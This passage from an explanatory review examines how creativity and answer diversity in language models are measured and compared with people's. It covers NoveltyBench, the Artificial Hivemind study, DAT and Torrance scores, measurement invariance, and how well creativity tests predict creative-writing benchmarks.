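A model that tells the same excellent riddle ten times, with a quality of 9, has a utility of 2.0, while a model that tells ten different mediocre riddles, each with a quality of 5, has a utility of 5.0. Utility also depends on how early a new riddle appears. The first model's utility would rise to 3.6 if it told a second excellent riddle on its second try, but only to 2.3 if it did so on its tenth.

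| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The two small models at the bottom gave by far the most varied answers. Gemma 2 2B also had the highest utility of all 20 models, but Llama 3.2 1B lost most of its advantage because its answers were poor. These models are now old, so the table is better evidence about the measure than about current systems.

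Scores on this benchmark have a ceiling below ten for some prompts. One prompt is to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, and ten rolls of a real die would show only about eight different numbers on average. The classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers on 79% of 100 held-out pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. If it wrongly separated one equivalent pair in ten, a model that gave ten equivalent answers would have a 61% chance of scoring 2 or more. Errors of that size matter when models score between 1.8 and 2.9.

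The result also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. When Zhang and colleagues kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models gave about as many distinct answers as eight people who had each written one. Rewording the request or telling the model to be a "producer of unique answers" helped only slightly. So these models could produce varied answers, but did not do so by default. A test therefore needs to keep earlier answers in the conversation if the claim is about what one user can get from a long conversation, and to start a new conversation for each answer if the claim is about what a million separate users will receive.

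#### Repetition across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measure variety by comparing embeddings of a model's answers. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity of every pair of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

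Different models' answers also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all come from one if every model repeated only itself.

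Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Using the original answers, they measured the similarity of pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8 under one sampling method. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, a real excess but a much smaller one than the original comparison suggested.

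The original study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time, and it reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of those answers, and found the river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. In answers from 15 newer models, the river appeared 81% of the time. Their correction is right, but it doesn't show that the original answers were more varied, since nine in ten used the same metaphor. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a poor example of how models usually behave.

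Neither study shows that models repeat themselves more than people would on these requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they may repeat themselves too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants but discarded it because they suspected that most of the answers came from chatbots. Wenger and Kenett found evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's on standard creativity tasks, but this may not hold for mottos and metaphors.

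The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread out considerably in embedding space, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. The spread in embedding space may reflect new phrasing as well as new ideas.

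Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, avoid some of this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups, −Σ P log P, where P is each group's share of the probability. A model that tells one riddle nine times in ten and another the rest of the time has an entropy of 0.33, and a model equally likely to tell any of ten riddles has 2.30. On 50 problem-solving tasks, this measure's agreement with people's judgements of which model had the broader ideas was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for embedding similarity. The improvement is modest, and neither measure is good enough to replace human checks.

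### Capable models that repeat themselves

The small models' lead in NoveltyBench is part of a wider pattern. Schapiro and colleagues found negative correlations with general capability, −0.59 for the Hivemind data and −0.32 for NoveltyBench utility. The second correlation is weaker partly because utility rewards quality, which capable models tend to have. It also rests on only about 30 models, so it could be due to chance. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that entropy stayed flat or fell as models became larger or newer.

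The repetition is easy to see in the DAT because the answers are single words. Schapiro and colleagues collected 40 lists, or 400 words, from each model at each temperature.

| Model | DAT rank of 55 | Most repeated word at temperature 1.0 | Distinct words at 1.0 | Distinct words at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | quasar, 39 of 40 lists | 98 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | justice, 40 of 40 | 131 | 124 |
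| Command R+ | 14 | galaxy, 7 of 40 | 351 | 359 |

Doubling the temperature to 2.0 had no effect on the two leading models, and at that setting GPT-5.4 used "quasar" in all 40 lists. The service may have ignored the setting for some models, since not every developer supports it, but a user of the same service would get the same repetition. Hou and colleagues classify the DAT as a measure of diversity, which is reasonable for the words within one list, but the model with the highest score was among the most repetitive across lists.

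Instruction tuning seems to be part of the cause. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT to five models before and after this training. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of distinct words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The effect varied widely across models. Llama 3.1 8B still used 236 distinct words after tuning, but Llama 3.2 3B fell from 341 to 13 and put "basket" in every list. Qwen2.5 7B lost variety and scored lower. A plausible reason for the lost variety, offered by Zhang and colleagues, is that this training often teaches a model to associate each prompt with a single highly rated response.

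We can't tell from five small models how much of the negative correlation with capability comes from instruction tuning, and the most capable models also differ from weaker ones in size, training text and developer. The result does show that one change to a model can raise its creativity score while reducing the variety of its answers.

Low variation in a model's answers can also make its score look more trustworthy than it is. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B averaged 81.20 on the DAT over 120 lists, with a standard error of 0.01, the smallest of any model in the study. At a temperature of 1.0, it used 15 different words across 40 lists and included "apple" in all of them. Its score was almost perfectly repeatable because it kept giving nearly the same answer.

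## Comparing models with people

Schapiro and colleagues set an average DAT score of 78.4 for people beside 81.1 for language models. The gap of 2.7 points is evidence that models are better at divergent thinking only if the test works the same way in both groups. Psychologists describe this condition, measurement invariance, with an equation:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

Here the construct is divergent thinking. The loading is how many points a test-taker gains for each extra unit of it. The intercept covers everything else that raises or lowers a whole group's scores, and the error is random variation, which averages out over many answers.

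Suppose people average 0 on the construct and one unit is worth 5 points for both people and models. People's intercept is then 78.4. If models have the same intercept, they are ahead by 0.54 units. If the models' intercept is 81.1, they also average 0, and the difference in intercepts explains the whole gap. If it is 82.1, models score higher than people despite being slightly worse at divergent thinking. The average scores are the same in all three cases, 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

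Word choice alone could shift an intercept. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) noticed that GPT-4 mixed abstract nouns such as "freedom" and "philosophy" with the names of objects, while people mostly named things like dogs, cars and trees. They suggest that this mix may have inflated the model's scores. Nakajima and colleagues showed that picking words at random has a similar effect.

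If only the loadings are equal, researchers can still compare relationships, such as whether the construct is as closely related to good story-writing among models as among people. To compare averages, they need equal intercepts too. Under the strictest version of the condition, given by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they belong to.

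### The record on people

He and Wong (2021), in *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores*, note that studies of men's and women's creativity have rarely tested invariance before comparing averages. Most differences in those averages are small, but when He and Wong tested 206 students in Hong Kong, the men's scores generally varied more than the women's. They also cite a study of a drawing test in which boys' scores had 1.62 times the variance of girls', with 3.4 boys for every girl in the top group.

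Boys may really vary more in creativity, but a larger loading in the equation would also spread out their scores. If error were negligible, a loading 27% higher among boys would produce that ratio even if boys and girls varied equally in creativity. Comparing the top scorers would then be misleading, even though comparing the averages would be fair.

Creativity scores are also hard to compare between languages and cultures. He and Wong translated their test into Chinese and had two other academics translate it back, which checks whether the questions mean the same thing but not whether they are equally easy. Students who never see a printed newspaper may think of fewer uses for one, however creative they are. *Unravelling the tapestry*, a cross-cultural study, used a short form of the Torrance Tests partly because it had proved reliable and valid in various cultures. Even so, a test can rank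 people well within each of two countries and still give everyone in one of them a few extra points. The same problem arises between age groups, since a question can become easier or harder as the objects in it go out of use.

To test invariance, researchers usually start with a statistical model that describes the scores well in at least one group, then check whether first its loadings and then its intercepts can be the same in the other group. Even the first step is difficult for divergent thinking. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, gave people both forms of the Torrance Tests and an intelligence test, and none of the nine models they had planned to try fitted the results well.

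#### Instructions, setting and time

A test can also measure different things in the same group of people, depending on the instructions. In *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, Kleinkorres, Forthmann and Holling (2021) had 51 people list uses for 16 objects. They asked for as many uses as possible in half of the tasks and for unusual uses in the other half. The second instruction produced fewer ideas, but they were more creative and more varied. The paper also describes an earlier study in which reasoning ability predicted the quality of ideas when people tried to be creative, but did not significantly predict the number of ideas when they tried to produce many. The two instructions may therefore draw on different abilities. The evidence is mixed, however, because in the 2021 experiment an extra mental task did not disrupt one kind of thinking more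 than the other.

The effect of the setting is less clear. In *Discretion and contextual influences on creative thinking*, Tadik, Runco and Bahar (2025) asked 200 people to imagine renaming famous monuments at a party with friends and renaming films while on probation at a job. They expected the party to encourage originality and found that scores differed between the two settings. But their published averages add up to slightly more original ideas on the job (19.0 against 18.1 across three tasks). Because the setting always changed along with what people were renaming, either could explain the difference. Comparing a person's answers about one object with a model's answers about another has the same problem.

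Time limits affect only the people in these comparisons. Olson and colleagues allowed two minutes per object, Hubert and colleagues three, and He and Wong five, in a relaxed, game-like atmosphere. People's later ideas are usually more original than their first, so a short limit probably lowers people's average score. Older experiments that removed time limits for schoolchildren had mixed results, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

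### Comparisons since 2022

Early comparisons contradict each other. According to Hubert and colleagues, Stevenson and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than GPT-3 on the AUT. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots on the same test. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Guzik and colleagues (2023) placed GPT-4 in the top 1% on the Torrance Tests for both originality and fluency. These two scores are partly linked, because the originality score rises with the number of answers, which is what fluency measures.

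*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* attributes such contradictions to differences in method. Those differences are probably only part of the explanation, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 were very different models. Both are now several generations old, so these studies are better evidence about how to compare models with people than about how current models would perform.

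#### The same number of answers

Hubert and colleagues dealt with the fluency problem by pairing each of 151 paid participants with a separate GPT-4 session. If a person gave six valid uses for a fork, the researchers asked the paired session for six. The table compares the two groups on the AUT. The originality scores are semantic distances from the object.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per object | 3 minutes | No limit |
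| Number of uses | As many as they liked | The same number as the paired person |
| Words per use | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| Originality, fork | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Originality, rope | 0.68 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on both objects, a fork and a rope, but its answers were more than four times as long. Length alone can change a semantic-distance score, so matching the number of answers did not make the two sets comparable. The object also mattered as much as the group, since people's uses for a fork scored the same as GPT-4's uses for a rope.

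Hubert and colleagues also gave people and the model different instructions. They told people that creative quality mattered more than quantity, but left this out of the model's prompt because they had fixed the number of uses. On a second test, which asked about the consequences of impossible events, they added the question "What problems might this create?" to the model's prompt. This question may have steered the model towards a particular kind of answer.

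Their DAT comparison was better controlled, because both groups had the same instructions and no time limit. GPT-4 averaged 84.56 and people averaged 76.95. However, GPT-4's 151 lists contained only 317 different words, with "elephant" appearing 98 times, while the people's lists contained 748. Hubert and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has higher creative potential than people, but add that its ideas could be far less feasible or appropriate, qualities that semantic distance does not measure.

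#### Which people?

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) ran the DAT on a much larger scale, with 100,000 people and 500 lists from each model. People and models received almost identical prompts and were scored the same way. The researchers also asked each model for ten words without the DAT instructions. Every model scored higher with the instructions, so the models were at least responding to them.

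In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, GPT-4 at a high temperature averaged 85.6, above 72% of the people. This is less impressive than Hubert and colleagues' result, mainly, it seems, because the two studies recruited different kinds of people. Hubert and colleagues used paid participants from an online research platform, who averaged 76.95. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used volunteers who had found the test's website through news articles, social media or word of mouth, and who may be unusually interested in creativity.

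A model's lead over people depends partly on which people it is compared with. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a third sample of 26,585 people from 159 countries, who averaged 80.86. If scores follow a bell curve, a list that scores 84.56 beats about 89% of Hubert and colleagues' participants but only about 71% of this sample. Schapiro and colleagues' average model, at 81.1, would lead Hubert and colleagues' participants by 4.2 points and this sample by 0.2. Some of the differences between studies come from scoring rules, since Zhuo and colleagues, for example, scored all ten words and the usual rule counts seven. But the choice of human sample alone could plausibly produce a gap as large as 2.7 points.

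#### The best people against the average model

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also report that no model released up to June 2025 scored above the average of the top half of people. They take this as a sign that the most demanding creative jobs are safe for now.

The comparison favours people because it picks the top half by the same scores it then compares with the models'. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the whole group, or about five points on the DAT. Some of those people were lucky that day, and given the DAT's retest correlation of 0.73, about 1.4 of the five points would disappear if they took the test again. The models had no such advantage, since the researchers averaged all their lists, not just the better half. Koivisto and Grassini's result raises a similar question. They compared 256 people with only three chatbots, so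 the best human idea should be good even if the typical person does worse than the chatbots.

The gap between models and people may well be real, but it concerns naming words with distant meanings, which is weak evidence of how models compare with novelists or designers. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues themselves call for expert judgements of written work.

They also compared texts, using a measure of how far apart in meaning a text's words are. People's haikus scored higher than the models'. But the human poems came from a website devoted to haiku, and its contributors were probably practised writers. The researchers found that the human poems also strayed further from nature, the traditional subject of haiku. A poet who ignores that convention can use a wider range of words, so the models may have scored lower because they followed it. In the equation, such an effect is a difference in intercepts,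 this time in people's favour.

Zhuo and colleagues use their human average only as a reference line, which is safer. They mainly asked whether larger models do better. Among 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), scores rose with size but levelled off among the largest.

### A questionnaire that failed

Researchers have tested invariance between people and models more directly with personality questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire that about a million people had answered online (*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, 2023). Respondents rate statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some statements are reversed, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The scorer subtracts answers to reversed statements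 from 6.

The researchers measured agree bias, the average score on the ordinary statements minus the average on the flipped ones. It was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which often agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

An average score can hide that a program gives the same answer to every statement. Suppose a program answers 4 to everything on a scale of 1 to 5, and half of the statements are reverse-scored. Its answers to those statements become 2 and the rest stay at 4, so its average is 3, a normal human score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues conclude that a similar average is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that people and models share a trait.

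In people, answers to a well-known questionnaire fall into five clear groups, one for each of five personality traits. In a second experiment in the 2023 study, none of the three models produced those groups. Later papers report other problems with giving models psychological tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models describe themselves in more socially desirable terms as they answer more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports that changing the language of a test moved scores by 5% to 20.2% on 43 of 112 scales. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views, and found that the scores did not match the models' behaviour and sometimes ran opposite to it.

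This evidence doesn't transfer directly to creativity tests. Questionnaires ask test-takers to describe themselves, and a model may have nothing stable to describe, whereas the AUT asks for uses that anyone can read and judge. But the evidence does show that similar average scores are no reason to assume a test measures the same thing in models and people.

#### A check with many objects

The AUT has no reversed questions, but researchers could check it in another way, even with a single model. If loadings and intercepts are the same for people and the model, then on each object

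gap between model and people = loading of that object × difference in the construct

An object's loading is how strongly its scores depend on creativity. If a test is invariant, meaning that it measures creativity the same way in models and people, the gap between their average scores on each object should be proportional to that object's loading. Researchers can estimate the loadings from people's answers alone. In Hubert and colleagues' data, the gap was 0.11 for the rope and 0.05 for the fork, so invariance would require the rope's loading to be about twice the fork's. That is possible, since people's scores also varied more for the rope, but two objects are too few to tell. With twenty objects, gaps unrelated to the loadings would be good evidence against invariance. Gaps that matched the loadings would be weaker evidence for it, because an advantage unrelated to creativity might happen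 to be largest on the same objects.

### Who is the test-taker?

The standard method needs many test-takers, and researchers disagree about what counts as one when the subject is a language model. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population in which each answer comes from a new individual. Studies have defined the test-taker in at least three ways.

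Hubert and colleagues treated each GPT-4 session as a participant, so their statistical test compared 151 people with 151 sessions of one model. The sessions are closer to one person taking the test 151 times and forgetting it each time. Extra sessions make the estimate of the model's average score more precise. The scores of its lists had a standard deviation of 3.05, so the standard error was about 0.25, and a hundred times as many sessions would reduce it to about 0.025. But the result would still be the average of one model, and the variation between its sessions depends partly on the temperature.

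Sessions are also poorly suited to an invariance test. When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ran their questionnaire without further prompting, the answers varied too little to analyse, even at higher temperatures. They then gave the model a short persona, such as "I love to hike", before the questions. The answers varied more, but the variation came from the personas, so it probably mostly reflects how the model portrays different people.

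Treating each model as a participant makes better sense for claims about language models in general, but there are few independent models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 of them, many of which derive from a handful of base models. Suppose ten base models had 450 descendants each, and the scores of models with the same parent correlated at 0.9. The number of independent models that would give an equally precise average is

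4,500 / (1 + 449 × 0.9) ≈ 11

Separately trained models aren't fully independent either, since their developers use much of the same web text. Zhuo and colleagues studied 35 models from ten families. They collected 700 lists from each model to get about as many lists as they had people, and first analysed the lists as separate cases. They got the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with one value per model, which any study of this kind should also do.

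Waiting for more models may not help much, because the population keeps changing. Researchers who calibrated a test on 2023 models would have to show that it still worked on 2026 models. However, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that experimenters can change a model's instructions, the order of the questions or even the model's training and observe the effect on the same model, which they can rarely do as cleanly with a person.

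The right unit to sample depends on the claim. Repeated sessions are enough to show that GPT-4, with a given prompt and settings, outscored a particular group of people. A claim about language models in general requires testing many models, and a claim about how a model answers under any reasonable instruction requires testing many prompts. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's average DAT score by telling it to vary the words' etymology, so a comparison based on one prompt may not hold with another.

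### Comparing only the products

One reply is that two stories can be compared even if their writers don't share a psychology. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues liken using human tests on models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. But a story exists regardless of who or what wrote it. If readers prefer a model's stories to those of a group of people, that preference is real even if the model has no trait that corresponds to human creativity.

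This seems right, and it rescues a good many comparisons. But it doesn't remove the problem of invariance, which returns with the judges:

rating = intercept + loading × quality of the story + error

Judges may consistently score model stories too high because they like polished prose, or too low because they suspect a machine wrote them. The LLM judge in Tutone and colleagues' study seems to have favoured machine-written prose. Hiding who wrote each story helps, but judges may still recognise the style. People and models also need the same brief and length limit, and a clear rule about time and drafts.

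The narrower claim also loses most of a test's usefulness. Psychologists ask people for uses of a brick because they hope the answers reveal an ability that also shows up elsewhere, and they have modest evidence of this in people. A comparison of products alone gives no reason to expect it. Hubert and colleagues' AUT results would support the claim that GPT-4's uses for a rope and a fork were further in meaning from those objects than the uses 151 paid participants thought of in three minutes, but not a prediction about its slogans or short stories. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues add that even rankings of models tend to stay stable across related tasks only when the models have trained on the same data. A model's lead over people on one task may therefore not hold on another.

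A comparison between a model and people applies only to the people who took part and the kind of task they were given. Suppose an advertising agency wants to know whether a model writes better slogans than its copywriters. It could give both the same brief, ask for the same number of slogans, and have clients choose without knowing the source. If the model won, the agency would have good evidence about those copywriters and that kind of brief, but it would need another trial before relying on the model for a different task, such as naming a perfume.

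## Checking scores against real creative work

An advertising agency that tries out a model on its own briefs doesn't need a creativity test. People use tests because such trials are slow, and because a few minutes of listing uses for a brick might predict years of work. That use is justified only if the scores predict real creative work, such as patents, paintings or stories rated by judges. Psychologists have collected this kind of evidence on people since the late 1950s. The evidence on language models is only a year or two old, and much of it compares one benchmark with another.

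### Torrance's pupils as adults

The main evidence for the Torrance Tests comes from pupils at two elementary schools and a high school in Minneapolis. Torrance tested them in the late 1950s, and researchers later asked them to report their creative aspirations and fill in a checklist of what they had since accomplished in the arts, research, inventions and new ways of working.

In 1999 Jonathan Plucker reanalysed the data from the elementary schools, using a statistical model that separates underlying abilities from measurement error. He estimated that divergent thinking scores explained just under half of the variance in adult creative achievement, with a contribution more than three times that of IQ. After fifty years, the scores correlated moderately with the former pupils' personal achievements but not with their public ones, which they helped predict only in combination with intelligence.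 Beaty and Johnson call Torrance's follow-ups perhaps the most compelling long-term evidence that such tests are valid, but they are too generous when they write that the fifty-year follow-up "further confirmed" it.

Baer objects that the checklists resemble the Torrance test, since many items on both ask people to make lists. Someone willing to write down twenty uses for a tin can may also be willing to write down twenty accomplishments, and the two scores will then correlate even if neither reflects creativity. He also distrusts self-reports in general. In one of his studies, fourth graders rated their own creativity in several areas, and experts rated what the children made. The two sets of ratings did not match at all.

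That study is weaker evidence against the checklists than Baer suggests, because it relied on children's opinions of themselves. On a checklist, adults mostly report events, and people usually know whether they hold a patent. The resemblance between the test and the checklist is a more serious problem, and one of Plucker's results is consistent with this. Verbal scores predicted achievement strongly but figural scores did not, and Plucker suggested that the checklists might favour achievements that depend on language.

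### What a correlation of 0.2 can predict

Averages over many studies are far lower than Plucker's estimate. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of the correlation between divergent thinking scores and self-reported creative achievement. Kim (2008) found a correlation of about 0.22, and Said-Metwaly and colleagues later found about 0.17. Intelligence test scores correlate with creative achievement about as strongly. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021) combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found 0.16.

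Suppose the true correlation between test scores and achievement is 0.2 and both follow a bell curve. The test then accounts for 4% of the variance in achievement (0.2²). People who score two standard deviations above average on the test, higher than about 98% of test takers, would average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in achievement, about the 66th percentile. The margin of error on that forecast is 98% as wide as it would be without the test. Among people in the top tenth on the test, about 17% would also be in the top tenth for achievement, compared with 10% if the test were useless.

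A correlation of this size has some use for selecting large groups, but very little for deciding about one child. If a summer school admitted the 100 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants, their later achievement would average about 0.35 standard deviations above that of all the applicants. These figures are rough because creative achievement doesn't follow a bell curve. Most people have little of it, and a few have a great deal.

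Measurement error lowers observed correlations, but not enough to reconcile 0.2 with Plucker's result. Yörük (2022) found an average reliability of 0.765 for the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, a self-report checklist covering ten fields. If a divergent thinking test has a reliability of 0.70, a correlation of 0.20 between the two scores implies a correlation of about 0.27 between the underlying qualities. Plucker's estimate corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.7. For error alone to reduce that to 0.2, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be about 0.08, but here it is 0.54. Plucker's sample, checklist or model must explain most of the difference.

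The scoring method also matters. In *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, scores on a short adult version of the Torrance Tests correlated with the achievement questionnaire at 0.15 when researchers followed the manual, which could be due to chance. When raters judged the creativity of the answers instead, the correlation was 0.32. In *Creativity in the Advertisement Domain*, working advertisers' creative achievement correlated at 0.35 with the number of ideas they gave on a divergent thinking test and at −0.009 with the originality of those ideas. Achievement seemed to be related to the quality of the answers in the first study but only to their quantity in the second, so neither result is enough to rely on alone.

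### Work that judges have seen

Baer prefers to have people make something and let experts judge it. He did this with 50 eighth graders, who also took a Torrance-type unusual-uses test. The table shows the correlation between their test scores and the experts' ratings of each kind of work.

| Work | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|
| Poems | 0.08 |
| Stories | 0.34 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.19 |
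| Equations | 0.09 |

With only 50 pupils, these correlations are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.56 for stories and from −0.20 to 0.35 for poems. A true correlation of 0.2 for all four kinds of work would fit the data reasonably well, and so would no correlation for three of them. Baer himself says the finding doesn't tell us much.

Baer also cites a 2003 study by Han, in which 109 people took two divergent thinking tests and produced work in three fields. No combination of test scores predicted any combination of results in the three fields. But a study of 109 people has only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, and a study of 50 has about a 28% chance. An 80% chance requires about 194 people. Baer asks for a few large studies comparing the Torrance Tests with creative work in several fields, which seems like the right request.

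Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Back to the Basics*, gave 99 undergraduates 15 minutes to make an abstract painting with acrylic paints, five brushes and a blank canvas board. The students received no other instructions. Five raters looked through all the paintings and then scored each for creativity from 1 to 7. The students also listed uses for a box, a rope and a pen, and took a drawing test in which they turned dots and lines into pictures.

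Scores on the uses task correlated with the painting ratings at only 0.077, compared with 0.281 for originality on the drawing test. Intelligence didn't explain the drawing test's correlation, because it was almost unrelated to the painting ratings (0.053). The result fits Baer's view that creativity is specific to a field, since the test closer to painting predicted painting better. With 99 students, though, the gap between 0.077 and 0.281 could be partly chance. A first abstract painting, made in a quarter of an hour for course credit, is closer to real creative work than a list of uses for a pen, but it's debatable whether it counts as real creative work.

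Some researchers have stopped using creativity tests because scores correlate weakly with creative achievement. Bates notes in *Creative Achievement* that they increasingly measure achievement directly, which for people can take years. A language model can write a hundred stories in an afternoon, so a long wait is no reason to skip checking a test of models against their actual work.

### Fifty-five models and seven benchmarks

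In the fullest study of this kind, Schapiro and colleagues gave 55 instruction-tuned models from ten developers four tests: the DAT, the Conditional DAT, the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE) and 30 items from the Remote Associates Test (RAT). They compared the results with the models' scores on seven benchmarks. Three cover creative writing, two cover variety and one, LiveIdeaBench, covers research ideas. The seventh, Kombine, has models find surprising but useful links between unrelated entries in a large public database and use those links to invent new concepts.

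Schapiro and colleagues define validity as the plain correlation between a test and a benchmark. General capability can inflate this correlation far more in models than in people. Intelligence explains under 3% of the variance in people's creative achievement (r = 0.16), while accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam explains 76% of the variance in models' creative-writing ratings on Chatbot Arena (r = 0.87).

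#### Specificity and its limit

Specificity removes this effect. The researchers fit a straight line that predicts each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score, subtract the prediction, and correlate the creativity test with what is left over. Let *v* be the correlation between the test and the benchmark, *a* the correlation between the test and MMLU-Pro, and *R* the correlation between the benchmark and MMLU-Pro. Then

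specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

The same formula works for people. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 34,610 people and found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. If *v* is 0.22, *a* is 0.25 and *R* is 0.16, the specificity is 0.18. The human tests predict achievement weakly, but little of that prediction comes from their overlap with intelligence.

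For models, a high *v* and a high *R* restrict what specificity can be. If a test ranks models almost exactly as a benchmark does, and the benchmark ranks them much as MMLU-Pro does, then the test has to resemble MMLU-Pro too. In exact terms, any three correlations must satisfy

1 + 2vRa − v² − a² − R² ≥ 0

Solving this for *a* shows that it lies within √((1 − R²)(1 − v²)) of *vR*. When *R* is positive, specificity is highest when *a* is at the bottom of that range. Putting that value into the formula gives, for a test with positive validity,

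|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

For Chatbot Arena, *R* is 0.87. A test that reproduced the Arena ratings exactly would have a *v* of 1, so the second term would be zero and the first would be √(1 − 0.7569), or 0.49. Even this test could not have a specificity above 0.49, because most of what it predicted would be capability.

The ceiling of 0.49 does not apply to every test. When *v* is 0.49, the bound on specificity rises to 1, which a test would reach if it measured only what capability leaves unexplained. The DAT's validity on Chatbot Arena was 0.49 and its specificity was 0.39, far below that bound. When a benchmark mostly follows capability, a single test should not be expected to have both high validity and high specificity.

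#### What the tests predicted

The table gives validity first and specificity second for the three writing benchmarks.

| Test | Chatbot Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| PACE | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.52 |
| RAT | 0.62 / 0.15 | 0.44 / 0.08 | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Conditional DAT | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.39 |

The DAT was the only test with statistically significant specificity on all three. PACE's specificity was significant on Chatbot Arena and Mazur. This counts in the DAT's favour, even though the greedy program scored highly on it.

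The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. On EQ-Bench, the DAT explains 28% of the variance that capability doesn't (0.53²). On Chatbot Arena, it explains 15% of the variance that capability doesn't, which is about 4% of the total variance in ratings because capability already explains three quarters of it. Divergent thinking tests also explain about 4% of the variance in people's creative achievement, but the match is a coincidence.

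The Remote Associates Test predicted writing scores on all three benchmarks, but not significantly once the researchers accounted for capability. This makes sense for a test with one right answer per item. At least a dozen models solved 28 or 29 of the 30 items, while the smallest Llama model solved none, so the test mostly separates small models from large ones. Psychologists published the items in 2003, and the larger models may have seen the answers.

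Although the Conditional DAT was revised so that random nouns would fail, it did worst of all. In the main analysis, it did not significantly predict any of the seven benchmarks. Its appropriateness score, which is used only as a pass mark, predicted Chatbot Arena ratings better (0.50, with a specificity of 0.33).

No test predicted variety. The DAT correlated at 0.30 with diversity on the Hivemind data and at 0.06 with NoveltyBench utility, and its specificity was −0.01 and 0.08, respectively. This is weak evidence that DAT scores and variety are unrelated, because the Hivemind correlation comes from 25 models and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.62. The results don't justify using a DAT score as evidence of variety, though the two may still be related.

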